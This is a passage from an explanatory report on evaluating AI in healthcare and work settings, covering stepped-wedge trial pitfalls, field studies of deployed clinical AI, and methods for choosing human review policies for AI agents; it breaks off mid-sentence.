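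The team found a serious fault in a pilot with 20 other practitioners before the trial began. Once the AI wrote the notes, the share of diagnosis codes with supporting evidence in the note fell from 79% to 35%. The new note template no longer displayed the diagnoses that doctors had entered, and accuracy recovered when the team put them back. If the team had found and fixed the fault during the trial, the early and late groups would have tested different products.

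### Interpreters at the Mayo Clinic

Barwise, Strechen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care*, used an algorithm to find hospital patients who preferred a language other than English and had complicated medical needs. The language service then sent the patient's nurse a message saying that an in-person interpreter would help and explaining how to arrange one. The trial ran across 35 units of the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, from May 2023 to June 2024, and more units switched to the intervention every 60 days.

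The study included 749 admissions without the messages and 672 with them. Patients got an interpreter at 1.02 times the rate with the messages as without them, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.29. Barwise and colleagues say that the findings support a larger trial. The interval is compatible with a useful benefit, but also with a delay of nearly the same size.

The messages could help only if a nurse read and acted on them and an interpreter was free. If there were too few interpreters, better selection of patients could only change who got one. By the reasoning of the previous section, shifting interpreters between patients would make the messages look more useful than they were, so it can't explain why the trial found no clear benefit. Patients moving between units with and without the messages could explain part of that result, since both groups would then contain people with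 some exposure.

### A chest X-ray trial in Brazil

A trial under way in Brazil is testing LuAna, an AI system that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays. Under its protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026), nine cities switch to using LuAna at monthly intervals. Data collection started in January 2026, and the team expects to publish by January 2027.

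The primary outcome is how often the doctors' readings agree with those of specialist radiologists. This shows whether doctors use the AI's help, but not whether patients get treatment sooner.

Seasonal changes in respiratory infections may also cause difficulties. One set of period effects removes these changes only if they are similar in all nine cities, which may not be the case in a country the size of Brazil.

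### What goes wrong, and how to fix it

Problems are common in these trials. *Reported problems and responses during the conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Taylor, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 trials in healthcare and found that 62 reported problems connected with the design. Pilots did not always prevent these problems, as 22 of the 62 trials had run one.

#### Too few sites

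The median trial in the review had ten sites. With so few, the usual methods of analysis can produce too many false positives. *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* simulated trials with yes-or-no outcomes and found that, with few sites, no common method both avoided bias and kept the false-positive rate to the intended 5%. Statistical corrections for small numbers of sites help, but *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes*, a study of a related design, found that some risk remained with ten or fewer sites or with only one site per step.

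An estimate that changes a lot when the analyst leaves out one site is a warning sign. The best remedy is to randomise smaller units, as the Wisconsin team did, provided the units don't share a queue. Otherwise, the analyst should report a test that compares the actual switching order with all the other possible orders. Four freely randomised sites can switch in 24 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04. Five sites can switch in 120 orders, which lowers the minimum to about 0.008.

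#### Late switching

In 18 of the 84 trials, at least one site started earlier or later than planned. Taylor and colleagues describe sites delayed by a new record system or staff shortages, and two that refused to adopt the change.

Suppose hospital B in the worked example starts using the AI one period late, but the analyst codes it as starting on schedule. The estimated effect shrinks from −10 to −7.3 minutes. If all four hospitals start one period late, the standard model estimates an effect of exactly zero. By the time one hospital starts using the AI, the next is coded as having switched too, and the early gains at some hospitals cancel against the missing gains at others.

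Usage logs can show whether sites started late. In Houston, the number of active users each week was close to zero before each centre's switch date and rose sharply afterwards. Trials can allow for late starts by planning a transition period at each site and leaving it out of the analysis, which would restore the −10 if all four hospitals were late. For unplanned delays, the main analysis should follow the randomised schedule and a second analysis should use the actual start dates. Using only the actual dates could bias the result, because sites that are already struggling may be more likely to start late.

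#### Effects that grow with practice

Staff often need time to learn a new system, so its effect may grow with use. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) showed that the standard model then gives a weighted average of the effects after one period of use, two periods and so on, and that some weights can be negative. The table applies their formula to the four-hospital design, with many cases per hospital and an invented effect that starts at zero and grows.

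| Periods of use | True effect (minutes) | Weight in the standard model | Contribution (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −10 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −15 | −0.2 | +3.0 |
| Result | −7.5 on average | 1.0 | +2.5 |

The AI never lengthens a wait, yet the model estimates that it adds 2.5 minutes. When hospital D switches in period 5, it can be compared only with A, B and C, which are still improving with practice. The model counts part of their improvement as a general trend, so D's waits seem longer than expected. An analysis that makes only vertical comparisons has weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. It gives −2.5 minutes, which has the right sign but is only a third of the true average effect.

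A plot of the estimated effect against time since the switch shows whether the effect is growing. Kenny and colleagues' main remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each period of use and then average them. In this design, that raises the standard error by about 60%, and restoring the lost precision would take more than twice as many sites. Leaving out the first period after each switch loses less precision, but in simulations, *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) found that it reduced the bias without removing it when staff learned slowly.

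#### Software updates

An update changes the AI at every site on the same date, however long each has used it. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, found that the standard model gives fairly accurate estimates when effects change in this way. If an update at the start of period 4 doubled the saving from 10 minutes to 20, the standard model would estimate the saving at 13 minutes in the four-hospital design. The true average over periods 2 to 4, when hospitals with and without AI can be compared, would be 13.3 minutes.

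Modelling a separate effect for each period of use, which is the remedy for practice effects, is wrong here and would give 15.4 minutes. Lee and colleagues show that in other cases such a mismatch between the model and the kind of change can reverse the sign of the result. The analyst therefore has to decide before the trial which kind of change is more likely.

The simplest protection is a contract that fixes the software version until the trial ends. If the supplier can't agree, the team should record the date of every update and check for a jump at all the AI sites in the same week. The Wisconsin team compared notes made with and without the AI in rolling two-week windows and found no drift. AI agents change more often, and a later section covers how to evaluate them.

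#### Outside shocks

Taylor and colleagues list strikes, floods, new national guidelines and a rival facility that opened nearby. If such an event affects all sites equally, the period effect absorbs it. If it affects only one, it can distort the estimated effect of the AI. Suppose a strike lengthens waits at hospital D by 20 minutes in period 4. D is the only hospital without AI then, so the estimated saving rises from 10 minutes to 16.

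The team should keep a dated log of events at each site, written without knowledge of the results, and repeat the analysis without the periods those events affected. One trial in the review left out four periods in this way. Hemming and colleagues suggest giving each group of sites its own period effects when the groups are likely to follow different trends, as sites in two regions might. If several sites switch at each step, a single strike distorts the comparison less.

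### When a parallel trial is better

Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, argue that researchers should usually prefer a parallel trial when one is feasible, with half the sites getting the AI and half not. Randomisation normally protects a trial from confounding, but the stepped-wedge design makes time a confounder because observations without the AI come, on average, from earlier dates than those with it. *Cluster-Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* goes further and suggests describing such trials as before-and-after studies with a randomised order of roll-out.

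A stepped-wedge trial needs fewer sites than a parallel trial when sites differ a lot and the parallel trial has no data from before the AI. The advantage shrinks if the parallel trial has that baseline data. Suppose all four hospitals in a parallel trial spend two periods without AI, and then two of them use it for the remaining three. Under the assumptions of the precision table, with 100 cases per hospital and period, this trial's standard error is 5.8 minutes, compared with 5.2 for the stepped-wedge trial.

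In return, the parallel trial is much less sensitive to practice effects. With the growing effect from the earlier example, it would give −5 minutes, the true average over three periods of use, whereas the standard stepped-wedge analysis gave +2.5. If the AI works, the two remaining hospitals can have it as soon as the trial ends.

Researchers also defend the stepped-wedge design as fairer because every site gets the AI. Hemming and Taljaard reply that if people already know the AI works, there is no ethical reason to make any site wait, and if they don't, it is acceptable for some sites to go without it.

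They accept the stepped-wedge design when sites would take part only if guaranteed the AI during the trial, when the organisation can prepare only one or two sites at a time, or when the alternative is a roll-out without randomisation. In Houston, the doctors were reluctant to withhold software that the FDA had already cleared, and the vendor's team spent two days training staff at each hospital before it began using the software. With only four hospitals, a stepped-wedge trial was a reasonable choice, although the researchers could have included period effects in the main analysis from the start.

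## Observing how staff use the system

A trial can show whether an AI system shortened waits without showing what staff did differently. In the Houston stroke trial, only a later analysis of how teams used the app suggested that their group chat had mattered. In sociotechnical evaluation, researchers look for such explanations by studying a system together with the people, rules and organisation that determine how staff use it. They watch staff at work, interview them and compare what they learn with the system's logs.

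Logs alone leave a lot out. They may record that a nurse opened an alert at 10:05 and a doctor ordered antibiotics at 11:20, but not that the nurse put off phoning the doctor because he or she was resuscitating another patient.

Health researchers usually call this kind of study a process evaluation. *Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015) summarises the UK Medical Research Council's guidance and recommends recording whether staff used the new system as intended, how much they used it, and whether it reached the people it was meant for. If a trial finds no benefit, these records help researchers distinguish a system that doesn't work from one that staff hardly used.

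### How to carry out a study

1. Write down how the system should help. The evaluator lists who should see each output, what they should do next and why that should improve the outcome.
2. Visit before launch. Staff may already have informal ways of doing what the AI will do, which the official procedure leaves out.
3. Watch whole shifts, including nights and handovers. Someone who only visits on quiet mornings will miss the hours when queues form.
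4. Interview people in every role that sends, receives or acts on an output. Questions about recent cases work better than questions about opinions.
5. Collect the usage logs for the same shifts.
6. Compare the written procedure with what staff did, and ask them about the differences. Then return some months later, because people develop workarounds as they gain experience.

Detailed observation is expensive, so Moore and colleagues suggest collecting basic figures at every site and studying a few deliberately chosen sites closely.

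The team also has to decide whether to report problems as soon as it finds them. Moore and colleagues consider immediate reporting appropriate in a pilot. In a full trial, however, evaluators who keep fixing problems may produce a result that hospitals without evaluators can't repeat.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's AI system could detect the disease in a photograph of the eye with over 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

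*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of the system's use at 11 Thai clinics. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview nurses.

Before the AI, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks, and typically got the results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking ones by instant message and usually had an answer within days, sometimes hours. Because of this informal fast queue, an evaluator who compared the AI's ten minutes with the usual wait of one to two weeks would overstate the time saved for the patients most likely to need treatment.

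The main obstacle was image quality. The system did not grade photographs below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing photographs.

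To simulate this, a clinic needs to know the share of patients affected, which can be much higher than the share of images. If each patient has one photograph per eye and the system rejects 20% of photographs, between 20% and 40% of patients have at least one rejected, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs are rejected. Suppose 30% of patients have a rejected photograph, and 10% of all patients have disease that needs a specialist. If the clinic refers everyone with a rejected photograph, 37% of patients go to a specialist, even if the AI makes no mistakes on the rest.

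*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study of AI screening in Thailand. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy, but clinics referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients. The reasons included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease, so a clinic could not have worked out how many specialist appointments it needed from the accuracy figure alone.

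Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload every photograph. One nurse said a clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours. At 24 patients an hour, it would have screened 48 in that time.

The researchers changed the study's rules in response. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This saved patients unnecessary journeys but took time from specialists, who were already scarce.

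### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, an AI system that estimates which emergency patients will develop it within four hours. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitor the scores remotely, check the records of flagged patients and phone the emergency doctor.

Starting four months after launch, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The table compares the intended procedure with what the interviewees described, and lists how a hospital could measure each difference.

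| Intended procedure | What staff described | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse calls about each flagged patient | Nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling before shift changes and sometimes waited for more test results | Time from flag to call, by hour of day |
| The doctor takes the call | A doctor busy with an emergency could be out of reach for an hour or two | Time from first attempt to conversation |
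| The doctor learns of a possible case | Some doctors already suspected sepsis | Share of flags that come before the doctor's first order |
| The patient's team starts treatment | The doctor had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse to tell them | Time from call to treatment |

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' extra effort repair work. Sepsis Watch disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses had to find tactful ways to warn people who outranked them. Some began each call with details from the patient's record to show the doctor that they had reviewed the case. Accuracy tests had missed this work because they compared the model's predictions with patients' diagnoses, which didn't require anyone to phone a doctor. A hospital that installed the same software without such nurses might get very different results.

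The interviews also raised doubts about how useful the correct predictions were. One doctor said that a call from Sepsis Watch reliably came an hour after they ordered blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood. If so, the model was partly detecting the doctor's own suspicion. Such a prediction counts as correct in an accuracy test, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. This was one doctor's impression, which the hospital could check by comparing when cultures were ordered with when the model flagged the patients.

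Nurses rated the model's accuracy higher than doctors did. The nurses had received data on the programme's success, while several doctors were still asking for feedback on cases they had missed. Interviewing only the people who used the app would have given a more favourable picture.

#### From an observation to an input

The grouping of calls shows how an observation can become a number in a simulation. During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Calling about each patient separately would mean 21 calls a day, or one every 69 minutes.

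Suppose nurses wait until they have three patients to discuss before calling a doctor. Doctors then get only 7 calls a day, but the first patient in each group waits for two more flags and the second waits for one. The average delay is 69 minutes, more than a quarter of the model's four-hour prediction window.

Nurses may instead have grouped only patients who were already waiting for a call, which would add no delay. The interviews can't settle this, but an analyst can by checking the recorded time between each flag and call. The analyst can then use those delays in the simulation instead of assuming that nurses call immediately.

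After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients if doctors had already begun treating them or had clearly ruled out sepsis. If those patients made up two-thirds of the patients flagged, doctors would also get 7 calls a day, and no one would have to wait for a group to form.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses at another hospital system passed on about 55% of sepsis alerts to doctors. Patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics in time, but nurses may have passed on the clearest cases, so this difference doesn't prove that contacting doctors helped. Still, 55% is a more realistic starting point for a simulation than assuming that every alert reaches a doctor.

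### Interviews at the LungIMPACT hospitals

In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) studied the five hospitals in the LungIMPACT trial of chest X-ray prioritisation. Between September 2022 and January 2024 they carried out 34 interviews with hospital staff, 11 before the AI was in use and 23 after. They also interviewed seven people from the company that supplied the AI and held focus groups with 14 patients and carers.

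They sorted the findings with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), a checklist of things that can help or hinder a new way of working. It has five headings:

| CFIR heading | Meaning | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention characteristics | The tool itself | Staff valued a second pair of eyes but worried about false alarms |
| Outer setting | Laws, regulators and national bodies | Liability was unclear and guidance overlapped |
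| Inner setting | The hospital's workload and organisation | Triage seemed less useful where the service was already fast |
| Characteristics of individuals | What staff know and believe | Radiographers hesitated to overrule a flag because they were responsible for the report |
| Process | How the hospital introduces the tool | Installation was fairly smooth, and the company trained staff and gave support |

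The checklist helps researchers avoid overlooking a kind of obstacle, but it doesn't show which obstacle matters most.

#### Local workload

One urban teaching hospital had 13 radiographers who could report X-rays, including five assigned to X-rays requested by family doctors. Staff said the hospital already offered same-day CT scans after an abnormal X-ray, so they expected little benefit from triage. At a hospital without the capacity for same-day CT, a radiologist compared fitting in more urgent scans to squeezing a balloon, because it would delay other work. Triage could therefore bring little benefit if a hospital had little delay to remove or lacked the capacity to act on a faster report.

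Patients described even earlier delays, when family doctors dismissed their symptoms and didn't request an X-ray. LungIMPACT measured time from the X-ray, so it could not have captured those delays, and the AI could not have shortened them.

#### Over-calling

Staff feared that false alarms would lead to more CT requests, especially if radiographers played it safe by accepting flags they doubted. Some also pointed out that the AI analysed a single image, while they could consider the patient's age, history and earlier X-rays.

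The trial's records suggest that staff often overruled the AI. Woznitza and colleagues found that the AI's findings differed from the radiology report on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 81%. People who wrote the reports also said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly.

However, these figures don't show how many doubtful flags led to a CT scan. Comparing the trial's two groups can't show this either, because staff saw the AI's marks in both. The hospitals could compare their CT requests before and after installing the AI, using hospitals that didn't install it as a control.

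#### Governance

Staff didn't know who would be liable if the AI contributed to a missed cancer. They also had to follow guidance from several bodies, including the medical devices regulator, the institute that assesses value for money and NHS England. One radiologist called the regulations "a nightmare".

These obstacles can't easily explain why prioritisation failed to speed up diagnosis, since all five hospitals had managed to install the AI. They might explain why two other hospitals withdrew before using it. The researchers could not interview staff at those two, because the study's ethics approval covered only hospitals that had adopted the AI.

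#### What the interviews explain about the trial

Woznitza and colleagues attributed the trial's result to a lack of capacity to act on faster reports, and the interviews support this explanation. The radiologist's remark about the balloon is stronger evidence because it came before anyone knew the result.

The trial's records also provide a check on what staff said about same-day CT. If one hospital had done all 172 of the trial's same-day scans, they would equal 2.2% of X-rays at the smallest site but 0.3% at the largest. About 3% of patients in the whole trial had a CT scan within 14 days. The teaching hospital's account therefore fits best if it was one of the smaller sites and did most of the same-day scans. A count for each hospital would show whether this was the case.

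It is unclear whether the benefit varied with workload. Woznitza and colleagues found no significant difference in time to CT or diagnosis at any hospital, but two of the hospitals had only about 40 lung cancers each. Reporting times would be a better test because almost every X-ray has one.

The interviews also ended early. By the end of 2023, the trial had collected only 14% of the X-rays it would analyse, so staff had little experience of prioritisation and their views may have changed later. The researchers relied on interviews rather than close observation of reporting work, so they can't show how staff responded when a flag appeared. To explain why reporting was still slow, an evaluator would want to know how long flagged X-rays stayed unopened and what staff were doing meanwhile.

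### Generative AI in an office

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. They observed staff on site two days a week and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

Writing for Berkeley's business school, Counts reports that employees worked faster with generative AI but also took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without a manager asking them to. The researchers' article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describes the research as still in progress.

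An evaluation that timed single tasks would not detect this. If AI cuts the time per task by 20% and employees take on 30% more tasks, their total working time rises by 4%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much workloads would have grown without AI. In the Wisconsin trial of AI note-taking, work outside normal hours fell, possibly because a clinic's schedule limits how many patients a doctor sees, while office workers can keep adding tasks.

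A company could track the number of tasks per person and the times of the first and last logged activity each day, but these logs don't show whether people find the pace sustainable. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden) recommends that hospitals supplement logs with regular assessments of clinicians' experience and workload.

### How far to trust a small field study

Critics often point to small samples. Sandhu and colleagues stopped interviewing when they heard no new themes, which is a reasonable way to find common experiences but can miss rare ones. If one in five nurses uses a workaround, a random sample of eight has a 17% chance of including none of them. If one in twenty uses it, the chance is 66%. Interviews can show that a workaround exists, but estimating how often people use it usually takes logs or a larger survey.

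The choice of interviewees can also bias the findings. Managers at Duke invited staff to volunteer, and four of the 15 interviewees had helped develop Sepsis Watch. In the LungIMPACT study, the trial's lead investigator at each hospital passed on the invitations, and interviewees suggested others. Both papers disclose this, so readers can allow for it. Evaluators can reduce the bias by using logs to select frequent users, occasional users and people who have stopped using the system. Participant counts should also be consistent. The table of participants in Stavropoulou and colleagues' paper accounts for only 31 of the 34 staff interviews, and lists eight company employees instead of seven.

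Hindsight is another danger, because almost any disappointing result can be blamed on poor training or a lack of staff. Moore and colleagues advise researchers to analyse interviews and observations before they know the trial's outcome, where possible, and to state whether they did. *Study protocol of a mixed-methods evaluation of a cluster randomized trial* also recommends publishing the plan in advance. The LungIMPACT interviews took place before the result, and three social scientists with no role in the main trial analysed them. But two of the trial's leaders were co-authors and discussed the findings before they were final.

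Researchers could also record a prediction for each site. For the teaching hospital, they might have predicted that prioritisation would save less time than elsewhere because same-day CT was already available. If the hospitals then differed as predicted, that would be stronger evidence than the success of a general prediction that the AI wouldn't help.

Findings from one place may not apply to another. The poor lighting in Thai clinics may not be a problem in a well-equipped eye hospital, but any clinic can count the photographs that the AI rejects during a week of normal work. Staff may also follow the official procedure more closely while a researcher is watching. Researchers can check for this by comparing logs from shifts with and without an observer.

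## Evaluating an AI agent together with its human reviewers

An AI agent carries out multi-step work with tools, such as searching records, editing files and sending emails. Checking its work is harder than checking a mark on an X-ray, because the agent may have made a mistake at any of dozens of steps. Organisations usually deploy an agent with an oversight policy, which is a rule for which cases a person checks and when. The policy might send a reviewer every case, or only the cases the agent is unsure about, or require approval before certain actions. The same agent can have different error rates, costs and delays under different policies, so an evaluation has to cover the agent and the policy together.

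### How well people find an agent's errors

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review finished tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. Every task contained an error. In 23 sessions, users saw the instructions, the agent's progress and its output in a chat window. In another 23, they could also open a diagram of the steps the agent had taken. Users recognised that the task had gone wrong in 7 of the 23 sessions with the chat alone and 15 of the 23 with the diagram.

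Users who looked only at the output found the error in 1 of 10 sessions. One user saw three CVs in a folder and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed the agent had done its job, but the agent had accepted a candidate from a fictional place as living in Europe. In another task, the agent should have added only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet but added old ones as well. None of the five users who had only the chat noticed. Users who compared sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions.

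Every task in the study contained an error, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and the study can't measure how often reviewers raise false alarms.

### Benchmarks that grade finished work

Many coding benchmarks count an agent's change as a success if it passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who look after a software project, would have refused roughly half of the passing changes they reviewed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability.

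FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to close this gap by measuring whether a maintainer would merge a change, meaning accept it into the project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Changes are graded with hidden tests and a checklist written by maintainers, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

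The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in its announcement.

Both scores are closer to a workflow outcome than a test result is, but neither measures the reviewers' queue. A score of 49.1% means that maintainers would refuse about half the changes, and someone has to review all of them to find out which ones to refuse. Under the condition in the section on AI drafts, an agent with this score saves time only if a review takes less than 49% of the time needed to do the job by hand. For the freelance projects, the limit would be 41%. The benchmarks don't record review time, so a change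 that takes two hours to review scores the same as one that takes two minutes.

### Finding the cheapest oversight policy

READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a framework for working out how much human review an agent needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, demonstrate it on clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question about past care. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The procedure has four steps:

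1. Define success. In the study, the agent's answer had to match the reference answer, which was "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous".
2. Run the agent without supervision on representative cases, and record its answers along with anything that could help decide which ones to review. Sixteen agent systems each handled 750 cases and stated their confidence in each answer as a percentage.
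3. Find the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target, using half of the cases. The study's policies accept every answer at or above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. Because the review comes after the agent has finished, the team can try every threshold on the saved answers.
4. Test the chosen policy on the other half. The threshold stays fixed, and the policy qualifies only if the lower confidence limit of its reliability reaches the target.

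Reliability here is the share of cases that end with the right answer:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The fourth step guards against thresholds that fit the first half of the cases by luck. The system GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% on the held-out cases, just above the target of 76%, but it failed because its lower limit was 72.5%. To make such failures less likely, Chatrath and colleagues required each policy to reach the target plus 5 percentage points on the first half. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies then qualified, compared with 46% without the margin.

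#### Two agents with nearly the same accuracy

GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the first half of the cases correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2% of the held-out cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%.

If a hospital group audits 1,000 cases a day and we assume 15 minutes per review, it would need 98 reviewer-hours a day with GPT-5.4 and 74 with Sonnet 5. Twelve reviewers working eight hours each provide 96 hours. Their utilisation would be 0.77 with Sonnet 5. With GPT-5.4 it would be above 1, so the queue would grow every day.

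The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence ranks its answers. Sonnet 5 gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guesswork. If reviewers checked cases at random, they would need to review almost half of each agent's cases to reach 81%, the target plus the margin. Checking the least confident answers instead lowers this to about 39% for GPT-5.4 and 30% for Sonnet 5.

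An agent that reports 95% confidence when it is right 70% of the time can still be useful if it gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, because only the order of the scores matters. It also has to use enough different scores. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better. Yet Qwen needed 61.9% of its answers reviewed, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because the threshold available to Qwen gave it 87% reliability, far more than the target required. Buyers should therefore compare agents over a range of targets. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because across the 16 systems accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence ranked the answers.

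The team chose to compare GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 because, on the first half of the cases, their accuracy was close and their ranking differed. Choosing the pair this way makes the comparison less reliable than it looks. The next table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the results for the other half.

| 375 held-out cases | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before any review | 282 (75.2%) | 260 (69.3%) |
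| Sent to a reviewer | 111 | 147 |
| Wrong answers among those sent | 50 | 65 |
| Accepted without review | 264 | 228 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 43 | 50 |
| Reliability if reviewers get 90% right | 86% | 83% |

Here Sonnet 5 was also about six percentage points more accurate. GPT-5.4 was less reliable in the end despite more review, partly because it made more errors before review. The gap in review also depends on how success is defined. When the team also counted an answer as a failure if the agent had made a serious mistake in reaching it, the shares needing review were 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5.

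A review policy can use the AI's answer as well as its confidence. The team also tried reviewing every answer of "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", plus any other answer with low confidence. On average, this required slightly less review than using confidence alone (48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%), although the team had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Those two answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for "yes" and "no". An organisation should include simple rules like this among the policies it tests.

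#### Reviewer error and delay

READY lets an organisation measure how often its reviewers are right, but nobody reviewed the cases in this study, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, the share of cases needing review rises to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, or 172 and 104 reviewer-hours a day in the example above. The assumed rate is also the highest reliability that any policy in the study could reach.

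A constant 90% may be too high, because the policy sends reviewers the cases that were hard for the agent. Reviewers may also overlook errors when they start from the agent's answer. Suppose that they leave right answers alone and catch wrong ones as often as the users in Wu and colleagues' study did. With the chat alone, they would catch 30% of wrong answers, and about 69% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer for either agent. With the diagram, they would catch 65%, and about 84% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer.

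In the READY study, Sonnet 5's policy qualifies if reviewers succeed at least 67.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4's qualifies if they succeed at least 80.5% of the time. Sonnet 5's policy would therefore qualify with either display, though only just with the chat, while GPT-5.4's would qualify only with the diagram. This is only an illustration, because the users were not clinicians and reviewed different tasks. Still, what reviewers see on screen could decide whether an agent qualifies.

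The calculation leaves out delay. The paper lists delay among the assumptions an organisation has to supply, but it doesn't model a queue, and a case counts as a success whether a reviewer gets to it in ten minutes or ten days. The calculation also uses a constant success rate, which doesn't allow for busy reviewers checking less thoroughly, as they do in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. An analyst can add the delay by feeding the number of reviewed cases per hour into a queueing formula or simulation.

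The paper comes mostly from staff of Scale AI, which sells data labelling and AI evaluation. The company would benefit if businesses decided they needed hundreds of expert-labelled cases before deploying an agent. The team did publish results that went against its expectations, such as the one for the simpler policy, and designed the software so that others can add their own workflows. Independent researchers have not yet shown that policies that qualify under READY perform as predicted in the workplace.

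### Comparing with the human alone and the agent alone

Under the study's assumptions, reviewing every case would give 90% reliability, higher than either mixed policy, but would take 250 reviewer-hours a day. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose keeping a joint workflow only if it performs better than both the people alone and the agent alone.

A re-analysis of two studies, in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI, covered 8,723 judgements in six settings. It scored each judgement by how close the stated probability was to the truth. Clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians without it in all six settings, although two of the differences were small enough to be chance. However, they scored lower than the AI alone in all six. An evaluator who compared the joint workflow only with unaided clinicians would have recommended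 keeping it.

This doesn't mean that hospitals should remove the clinicians, because the scores cover only one judgement per image and leave out everything else a clinician does for the patient. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, which may have influenced their later answers. The ranking of AI alone, people alone and the two together can also differ in other settings. In a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%.

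#### Choosing which cases to replay

Once an organisation has deployed a joint workflow, it no longer sees what the person or the agent would have done alone. To find out, it has to replay some cases with a person or an agent working alone. Replays are expensive, especially if a senior engineer has to redo a day's work, so Khosravi and Huo developed a method called TEAM-DESIGN for choosing which cases to replay.

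It starts with a pilot in which the joint workflow, the human alone and the agent alone all handle the same cases. The pilot results are then used to give each later case two probabilities, one for a human-only replay and one for an agent-only replay. Within a minimum and a maximum, each is proportional to:

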